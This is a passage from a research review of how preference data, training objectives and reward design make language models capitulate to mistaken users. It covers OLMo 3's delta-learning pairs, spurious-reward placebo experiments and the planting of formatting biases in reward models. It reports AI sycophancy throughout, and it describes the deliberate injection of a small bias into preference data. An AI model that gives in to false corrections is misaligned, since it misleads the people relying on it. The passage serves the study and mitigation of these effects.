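SFT on answers with three headings made the model write fewer headings, because it usually wrote more than three. DPO with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading ones made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss compares the two answers, so the features they share largely cancel out. The extra heading doesn't cancel, so training pushes the model towards more headings, and nothing in the loss sets three as the target. When both answers had three headings, DPO left the number almost unchanged, so running DPO wasn't enough by itself to cause the increase.

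Geng and colleagues argue that the same is true of quality, and that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. In their method, delta learning, a small model writes every chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family writes every rejected answer, with no judge to compare them. They trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The checkpoint's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models.

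But two teachers usually differ in more than quality. Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works for a simple classifier as long as the teachers' other differences don't reinforce the student's existing errors too strongly. Unrelated errors rarely do this when the classifier has many dimensions. If larger language models tend both to write better answers and to give in more readily to users, however, a student could learn to give in more readily while learning to write better answers.

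### Which part of OLMo 3's preference data raised capitulation

OLMo 3's preference data include about 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues used these data to investigate why the 7-billion-parameter model's capitulation rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO. They measured capitulation with 11 objections that don't include another answer.

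They first trained the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large portions separately. The judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%, so leaving out the rest of the data removed 55% of the rise. The delta-learning pairs alone gave 38.1%, more than the full dataset. These results are evidence about the actual cause because the runs used the real pipeline's data and starting checkpoint. Each portion provided only about half as much training as the full set, but that can't explain why the delta-learning pairs had a larger effect than the full set.

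The two portions may differ in their prompts as well as their answers. To isolate the effect of the answers, Blank and colleagues kept the delta-learning prompts and generated new answers with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They trained 15 new students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The table gives capitulation rates for some pairs, including the original.

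| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
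| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |

The student trained on the original pair gives in almost three times as often as the teacher whose answers it learned to prefer, so it isn't simply copying that teacher. Both OLMo 2 teachers give in often, but their students stay fairly close to the starting rate of 12.5%. As with the headings, the contrast between the teachers seems to affect a student more than what either teacher does alone.

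### Why the ratio between the teachers should matter

Blank and colleagues derive their prediction from DPO's implicit reward. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one, and let $p_C(y|x)$ and $p_R(y|x)$ be the probabilities that each writes $y$ in reply to $x$. Someone who sees answers $a$ and $b$, one from each teacher but in unknown order, can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that $C$ wrote $a$:

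$$\frac{p_C(a|x)\,p_R(b|x)}{p_C(a|x)\,p_R(b|x) + p_C(b|x)\,p_R(a|x)} = \sigma\big(\ell(x,a) - \ell(x,b)\big), \qquad \ell(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}.$$

DPO models the same probability as $\sigma(\beta h_\theta(x,a) - \beta h_\theta(x,b))$, where $h_\theta$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the student has made an answer. The loss is therefore lowest when $\beta h_\theta$ equals $\ell$, apart from a constant for each prompt, which gives

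$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In theory, the student therefore becomes more likely to do whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. Blank and colleagues approximate this contrast by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' capitulation rates, and it predicts the students' rates well ($R^2 = 0.76$). The model trained on the judged pairs also fits the pattern if $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the average rates of the many models that wrote its chosen and rejected answers.

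The derivation applies only to prompts like those in the training data. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference pairs have multiple turns, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of which shows the model wrongly giving in. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a student trained on ordinary requests will copy the contrast between its teachers when a user objects, though the regression is evidence that something like this happens.

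It is less clear that the relevant contrast is in sycophancy, because the teacher that gives in more is usually also the larger one. Replacing the ratio of capitulation rates with the ratio of model sizes slightly improves the fit to the 16 published single-teacher results, raising $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.82. The two ratios correlate at 0.85, so we can't tell from the regression which of them matters.

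The pairs in which the smaller teacher gives in more are the most informative, but their results differ. Among the OLMo 2 pairs, the student gave in more when the chosen answers came from the smaller, more sycophantic teacher. Among the Qwen3 pairs, the student gave in far more when the chosen answers came from the larger teacher, although that teacher was slightly less sycophantic. The difference in sycophancy and something related to size or quality may both contribute.

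Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had similar levels of sycophancy, but training the student to prefer the larger model's answers still doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. A developer who follows Blank and colleagues' recommendation to choose teachers with similar levels should therefore test the student as well.

### Reversing the labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected labels is the strictest of these controls. Both runs use the same text, prompts, loss and number of examples, and only the direction of the preference differs. With the original labels, the student's capitulation rate is 35% in the paper's text and 38.1% in its results table. With the labels reversed, it is 0.6%, about 12 points below the SFT checkpoint. The increase under the original labels therefore depends on which answers training favours, and neither DPO nor the text of the answers is enough to produce it.

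Reversal also changes much else, because it trains the student to prefer a very weak model's answers. Accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3% on the full test, which was the source of the 1,000 questions used to measure capitulation. The reversed model gave no readable choice within the length limit on 21% of the full test, often because it rambled. Unreadable answers can't explain its low capitulation rate, since it almost always gave a readable answer in both turns on the 1,000 questions.

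The reversed model still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option. The SFT checkpoint had given in to 97.5% of such objections, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. Even Qwen3-0.6B, which hardly ever gave in to a bare objection, gave in to 59% of those that named an option, slightly more than Qwen3-32B. The main result is therefore about objections without an alternative answer, and the teachers might rank differently in another test.

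### How many pairs it takes

Blank and colleagues also trained students on random samples of the delta-learning pairs. Capitulation rose steadily with the number of pairs.

| Pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | All (about 125,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% | 38.1% |

Matching the official DPO checkpoint took about 75,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the data, and their attempts to remove the signal by filtering out suspicious pairs failed. But a run on fewer pairs also makes fewer updates to the weights. To separate the effect of data variety from the effect of more training, someone could train repeatedly on a sample of 10,000 pairs until the number of updates matched the largest run's.

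The pairs don't look sycophantic to a reader. A language-model judge labelled 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a position the user had taken. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone who inspected these data before training would probably have expected less sycophancy.

### The same loss on Tülu 3

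Tülu 3's official DPO stage lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept its SFT checkpoint and preference prompts but replaced the answers, using chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%, and training on OLMo 3's preference data instead raised it to 28.6%.

This shows that delta-learning pairs are enough to raise capitulation in a second model family. It doesn't show that they cause any capitulation in the released Tülu 3 model, whose developers used a judge to compare answers from many models. DPO therefore doesn't always make models give in more often, since Tülu 3's DPO stage didn't have the effect that OLMo 3's had on the same test. The comparison between the two kinds of preference data isn't perfectly controlled, because the result for the original data comes from the Allen Institute's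 own checkpoint, and Blank and colleagues don't report retraining on that data with their settings. But small differences in settings seem unlikely to turn a fall of 4 points into a rise of 16.

### Changing the loss while keeping the data

To test whether the effect depends on DPO itself, Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on the full preference dataset with six other objectives. Like DPO, all six learn from both desirable and undesirable answers, but they combine them differently. The researchers also ran SFT on the chosen answers alone.

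| Objective | Capitulation | Second answers without a readable choice |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

Every objective that used rejected answers produced at least as much capitulation as DPO. SFT raised capitulation 46% as much as DPO did. The APO-Down figure is unreliable because that model often failed to repeat its correct first answer and nearly half of its second answers were unreadable. The ORPO figure doesn't have this problem.

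Switching from DPO to SFT changes the data as well as the loss, because SFT discards the rejected answers. The rise might be smaller under SFT because the imitation loss has a weaker effect, or because the model was never trained on the rejected answers, which Qwen3-0.6B wrote.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of mathematical solutions, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Correctness explained some, but not most, of what the model learned. The paper also cites earlier findings that DPO often works more by pushing a model away from rejected answers than by pulling it towards chosen ones. The results for the OLMo 3 students fit this pattern. With Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected teacher, capitulation reached at least 28% whether the chosen teacher had 4, 14 or 32 billion parameters. These students may have learned more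 to avoid resembling the very small model than to resemble the larger one.

An experimenter could use imitation to train on the same text as DPO by including both answers, with a label in the prompt such as "good answer" or "poor answer", and then test with the "good" label. If capitulation rose as much as under DPO, training on the labelled contrast would be enough to produce the effect, and the form of the loss would matter little. Blank and colleagues did not run this control. They also used a learning rate five times as high for SFT as for DPO, and adjusted the settings for some of the other objectives. Different losses need different settings to work well, but the comparison is therefore between whole training methods, not just loss functions.

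Reversing the labels under the same loss reversed the result, and changing the method while keeping the same chosen answers also changed the result. The combination of data and objective therefore caused the rise. Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers added about 10 of the 19 points over imitating the chosen answers alone. DPO produced no larger a rise than the six similar objectives.

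### Whether the runs were repeated

Blank and colleagues report one training run per condition. Their margins of error, mostly below one point, account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between seeds. Liu and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.3 points across seeds for opinions after SFT and DPO. If capitulation varies by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. At that upper limit, the 10-point gap between SFT and DPO would be about three standard errors, while the 2-point gap between DPO and KTO would be less than one and could come from seed variation alone.

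Some indirect evidence also suggests that seeds had little effect. The rate rose at every step as the number of pairs increased, and the three students that learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers all ended below 1%. Seeds couldn't plausibly explain the reversal result. Still, repeating a few of the key runs could have settled the smaller comparisons with little extra compute.

### Training data written to remove sycophancy

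Training on controlled data can also reduce a behaviour. In an early example, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used SFT instead of preference pairs. They turned labelled examples from 17 language datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented user, with a biography, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

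The team fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps, mixing five parts of these data with one part of ordinary instruction data. On questions without a correct answer, the models then matched the user's opinion 4.7 to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. Before this training, the models tended to agree with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when a user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected such sums almost every time. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept them every time, even when the user had not endorsed them.

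Wei and colleagues suspected that examples would train a model to ignore the user's opinion only if the model could already classify the claim correctly. For each model, they therefore removed the claims it misclassified when no opinion was given. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the sums with this filter and erratic without it. This shows that two datasets with the same template can have different effects, depending on whether the model could already classify their claims correctly.

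All the sums in the test were false, so a model that had learned always to disagree would have passed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test true sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when the prompt contained no opinion. More importantly, the experiment shows that such data can reduce sycophancy, but not that a lack of such data caused it, because extra training, like an instruction in the prompt, can offset a behaviour whatever its origin.

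Later experiments have added better controls. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained two small chat models with DPO on 1,000 pairs that favoured disagreeing with a mistaken user. A "sham" run used the same prompts and the same number of updates but assigned the chosen and rejected labels at random within each pair. If both runs change the model in the same way, the change comes from running DPO on this text, not from the preference for disagreement.

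*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes another way to build controlled examples. In its SFT runs, a model first answers a question with no opinion in the prompt, and that answer becomes the target for every version of the question that includes an opinion. This turned 4,998 answers into 14,222 training pairs. In one model's data, some answers had lost their reasoning because they hit a length limit. Training on them taught the model to skip reasoning altogether, until the researchers filtered them out. Researchers should check that their controlled data don't contain an accidental difference like this alongside the intended one.

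### Planting a small bias in preference data

Very few preference pairs are sometimes enough to bias a reward model towards certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example with bold type or lists from their preference data. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the chosen one had the formatting, and trained reward models on the mixture. To measure the bias, they had each model compare 200 new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted answer half the time.

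| Share of planted pairs | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of around 3 points, so the first two increases for bold type could be chance. The jump to 88.0% and the first increase for lists are far too large to be chance. Capitulation in OLMo 3 took tens of thousands of pairs. The responses in each planted pair differed only in formatting, so every pair reinforced the same preference. In delta-learning pairs, whatever causes capitulation is mixed with differences in knowledge, length and style.

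Zhang and colleagues next used several of these reward models to train chat models. For DPO, a chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The resulting models used more bold type and lists, and the kind of bias planted in the reward model affected which format increased most. But training with the reward model that had no planted pairs also increased both, so planting strengthened an existing tendency.

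The bias grew more when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a model trained this way was about as biased as one trained by ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias further. With repeated scoring, training can keep reinforcing new ways of exploiting the same preference.

In the same study, a reward model trained on the unfiltered preference data preferred bold type in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which an answer contained such formatting, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. The formatted answers in the real data therefore appear to have caused the reward model's bias. However, the deletion also removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at judging quality. Deleting a random 57% would have shown how much of the change came from having less data.

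### From controlled data to real pipelines and larger models

Planted pairs all favour the same feature, but people's preferences are less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of human preferences, preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In another human preference dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred reply scored higher on their measure of sycophancy in only about 52% of pairs.

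The OLMo 3 experiments suggest that even such weak preferences may do harm, since a signal too weak to notice in individual pairs can still change a model a great deal if it runs through enough of them. A few hundred uniform pairs can bias a reward model, but the same number of mixed human judgements might not. Measuring the effect of real preferences requires training on them with the suspected feature removed, as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting.

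It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. All of Blank and colleagues' student models had seven or eight billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to run their later experiments on much larger ones. Size can even reverse the effect of controlled data. Training on the same data made larger Flan-PaLM models reject false sums but made the smallest one accept them.

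Architecture may matter too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, on delta-learning pairs from OLMo 3's reasoning model. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B had again written the answers. The standard recipe made the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, which did not happen with a conventional model. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among the experts. The report covers effects on accuracy and helpfulness but not on capitulation, so it doesn't show that the pairs made this model sycophantic too.

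A direct test on a larger model is possible because the Allen Institute also releases a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with its data and checkpoints. Researchers could repeat its DPO stage several times with the original answers and several times with new answers from teacher models matched in size and sycophancy.

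## Changing the reward while the rest of training stays fixed

In reinforcement learning, the prompts and the reward are separate, so a researcher can change what training rewards without rewriting any data. The researcher puts several copies of one checkpoint through the same training stage, with the same prompts, sampling settings and optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), and varies only the reward. Naboulsi called for this experiment to find out why models fabricate citations. It comes closer than the earlier designs to testing whether a reward caused a drift. Swapping the loss on fixed preference data tests the form of the objective instead.

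The reward can take four forms:

- The real reward is the one the developer used.
- A placebo reward depends on a coin toss and carries no information about the answer.
- An inverted reward favours the answers that the real reward penalises.
- A corrected reward leaves out a suspected bias, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user, and keeps everything else.

The placebo is needed because reinforcement learning can change a model even when the reward means nothing. The effect of what the reward favours is the change under the real reward minus the change under the placebo:

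$$\big[Y(w_{\text{real}},p)-Y(w_0,p)\big]-\big[Y(w_{\text{placebo}},p)-Y(w_0,p)\big]=Y(w_{\text{real}},p)-Y(w_{\text{placebo}},p),$$

averaged over several seeds for each reward. The starting checkpoint's score cancels. An experimenter who can't measure a base model fairly, because it has never learned the chat template, can still estimate this effect.

A constant reward would be a poor placebo. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. If a coin toss decides which answers are rewarded, and eight out of 16 are, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, regardless of their content. A coin toss can cause more updating than the real reward, which has no effect on a question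 that the model gets right all 16 times. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each question would match the real reward's amount of updating more closely.

### Random rewards in mathematics

In the best-known placebo experiment, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards and kept everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

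| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Those that win a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Basing the reward on correct answers therefore accounts for 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain. Without the placebo, a reader would have attributed the whole gain to the correct answers.

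The 7.7-point difference is uncertain. The limited number of test questions alone gives it a standard error of up to 2.7 points, and differences between seeds would add to that. It also depends on when training stops and which test is used. After 150 steps, the correct reward had brought the model to 78.2% and the random reward to 65.0%, a difference of 13.2 points. By then, the run with the correct reward had nearly finished improving, while the run with the random reward was still catching up. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

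Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain from random rewards to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the original model to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 percentage points.

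*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what good prompting achieves without training. Their criticism weakens any claim based on the 29.1-point or 21.4-point gain alone. It applies less to the 7.7-point difference between them, because subtracting one gain from the other cancels the starting score.

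Two rewards can also produce similar scores while changing the model's behaviour in different ways. After 150 steps, the model trained on correct rewards used code in 47% of its answers, compared with 82% for the model trained on random rewards. With correct rewards, code use rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. A small difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two rewards had similar effects on other behaviours, and a claim about sycophancy needs a placebo run that measures sycophancy.

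Random rewards did little for other models. OLMo 2 improved clearly only with the correct reward, and Llama models usually stayed about the same or got worse without informative rewards. Forcing these models to use Python lowered their accuracy, in one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. The placebo effect thus depends on the starting checkpoint, so researchers can't subtract a placebo result for Llama from a real-reward result for Qwen.

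### Three explanations for the placebo's effect

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains why rewards assigned by coin toss can improve a model's performance. Clipping is a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, during one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping in three ways, the runs shown in the paper did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps. In further runs without clipping, performance improved or declined depending on the random seed.

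Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated this test on the same model and data and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed. That calculation doesn't settle the question, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero over many answers, whereas a small bias can accumulate. The repeated runs are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that clipping explains the whole effect. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the gains to clipping.

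A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of each test question and checked whether the models could complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of memorisation on MATH-500, but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 did not. The researchers then tracked perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both. The researchers also found that scaling certain neurons in Qwen could strengthen or suppress the gain on contaminated tests.

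This is good evidence that memorised answers contribute to Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't be the whole explanation. Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The team suggests that training made the format of the answers more regular or brought out abilities the model already had.

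The third explanation is that random rewards help only strong models. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. Random rewards raised its score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Without clipping, that run collapsed about 50 steps later. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, and even Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the researchers switched to harder training problems. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the team reports that both the Llama model's base and its teacher were contaminated on MATH-500.

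Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the expected loss of signal is $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 answers, this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when either 14 or two are right. The average loss therefore can't distinguish strong models from weak ones, and Chen and colleagues rely on a further result about which kinds of error cause it. Their theory helps explain why training on noise is more stable in strong models. A bigger problem is that it doesn't explain why those models' accuracy rises, because random rewards give correct answers an expected advantage of zero, however strong the model is.

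### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the third explanation by fixing the answers as well as the rewards. They took one OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from five billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned rewards by coin toss, then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

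| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

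With identical answers and rewards, the later checkpoint gained more on average, so the gain must depend on something about the weights being trained as well as on the quality of the answers. The evidence is stronger in the last two rows, because in the second row one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average.

Since the problems were newly generated, the model can't have memorised their answers. Task cues in the training prompt also mattered. The researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A checkpoint that began at 20.5% on real problems then reached 68.5% in its best run. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. A placebo run therefore needs the same training prompts as the real one, because the prompts alone can determine whether random updates have any effect.

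Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are right. They prove that the reward itself can't reveal this information. Two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys would produce the same answers, rewards and updates at every step, because the rewards don't depend on the answer key.

The proof assumes that nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. An experimenter who trains 16 placebo models and reports the best one violates this assumption, because picking the best one requires the answer key. The average gain is therefore the right measure of the placebo effect, and the best scores in the table mainly show how much the runs vary.

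They then trained OLMo 2 checkpoints from throughout pretraining and mid-training on correct and on random rewards. Early in pretraining, neither helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but almost all of that gain came from four of the eight runs. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

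So OLMo 2 can improve when trained on random rewards after all, at some checkpoints and on easier problems than those in MATH-500. The spread between runs is a serious problem for using random rewards as a placebo control. If half the placebo runs gain 55 points and half gain nothing, the average of eight runs has a standard error of about 10 points, and a single run would be almost useless.

### Varying the dose

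A placebo and a real reward give two conditions to compare. A dose-response design adds more conditions by varying how informative the reward is or how strongly training optimises for it. If the reward's content causes a behaviour, larger doses should usually produce more of it, while the same doses of a placebo should not.

One dose is the accuracy of the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, write $\rho^+$ for the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ for the chance that a right one doesn't. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the expected reward is

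$$\rho^+ + J\,c, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Subtracting the group's average removes $\rho^+$, so the signal is proportional to $J$. A perfect reward has a $J$ of 1, a coin toss has a $J$ of 0, and a fully inverted reward has a $J$ of −1. Flipping 40% of the rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2.

In theory, a model learns when $J$ is positive, drifts aimlessly when it is zero and collapses when it is negative, and Gupta and Joshi cite code-writing experiments consistent with this. However, performance doesn't fall in proportion to the share of rewards flipped. In one study they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

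The "incorrect" reward that helped Qwen favoured one particular wrong answer to each question, so it was not a full inversion. Shao and colleagues suggest that such answers often came from mostly sound reasoning. Inverted rewards can also contain mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 16.4% of the labels built from a model's wrong answers were correct.

Experimenters can also vary the dose by changing $\beta$, since a lower $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty and so means harder optimisation. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and agreeing scores 1 point higher than correcting him. At the optimum, training multiplies the 3:7 odds of agreeing by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the model agrees 54% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 76% at $\beta=0.5$. The table gives other cases.

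| Reward | No training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scores 1 higher | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| Coin toss | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreeing scores 1 lower | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| 1 higher on 35% of prompts, 1 lower on the rest | 30% | 28% | 28% | 30% |

In the first and third rows, the log-odds of agreeing change linearly with $1/\beta$, and the slope equals the reward advantage. A researcher can therefore estimate the advantage from the trained models and compare it with the reward model's scores. In the last row, agreement changes a great deal on every prompt, but the overall rate looks almost the same as under a coin toss. Because averages can hide such changes, researchers should fit the curve separately for prompts on which the reward favours agreeing and prompts on which it favours correcting.

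Using training length as the dose takes less compute, since one run provides many checkpoints. But the placebo's effect can also grow with time, as it did in Qwen, so a rise under the real reward doesn't by itself show that the reward's content was responsible. The comparison has to include placebo checkpoints from the same training steps.

Best-of-$n$ sampling varies how strongly the reward affects the output, without any training. The model writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to $1-0.7^n$, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 94% for eight. Choosing at random leaves the rate at 30%, so a random reward has no placebo effect. Best-of-$n$ therefore shows what a reward favours separately from the side effects of updating weights, which it can't measure.

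### When a reward amplifies sycophancy

The table assumes that all agreeing answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when rewards vary freely. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ agrees with a false claim in the prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ reweights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the average of $g$ under it is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the average of $g$ under the reference policy leaves a covariance:

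$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}=\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $q$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers respectively. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so a larger value there means harder optimisation.) Training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When the reference model almost always corrects the user, $q(1-q)$ is close to zero, so a moderate bias in the reward has little effect.

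When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When it is strong, rare answers with very high rewards can determine the direction. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are charming and score 6, giving agreeing answers a lower average of 0.3. Starting from a rate of 30%, agreement falls to 28% under weak optimisation ($\beta=5$) but rises to 77% under strong optimisation ($\beta=1$). A team that tested only weak optimisation would conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

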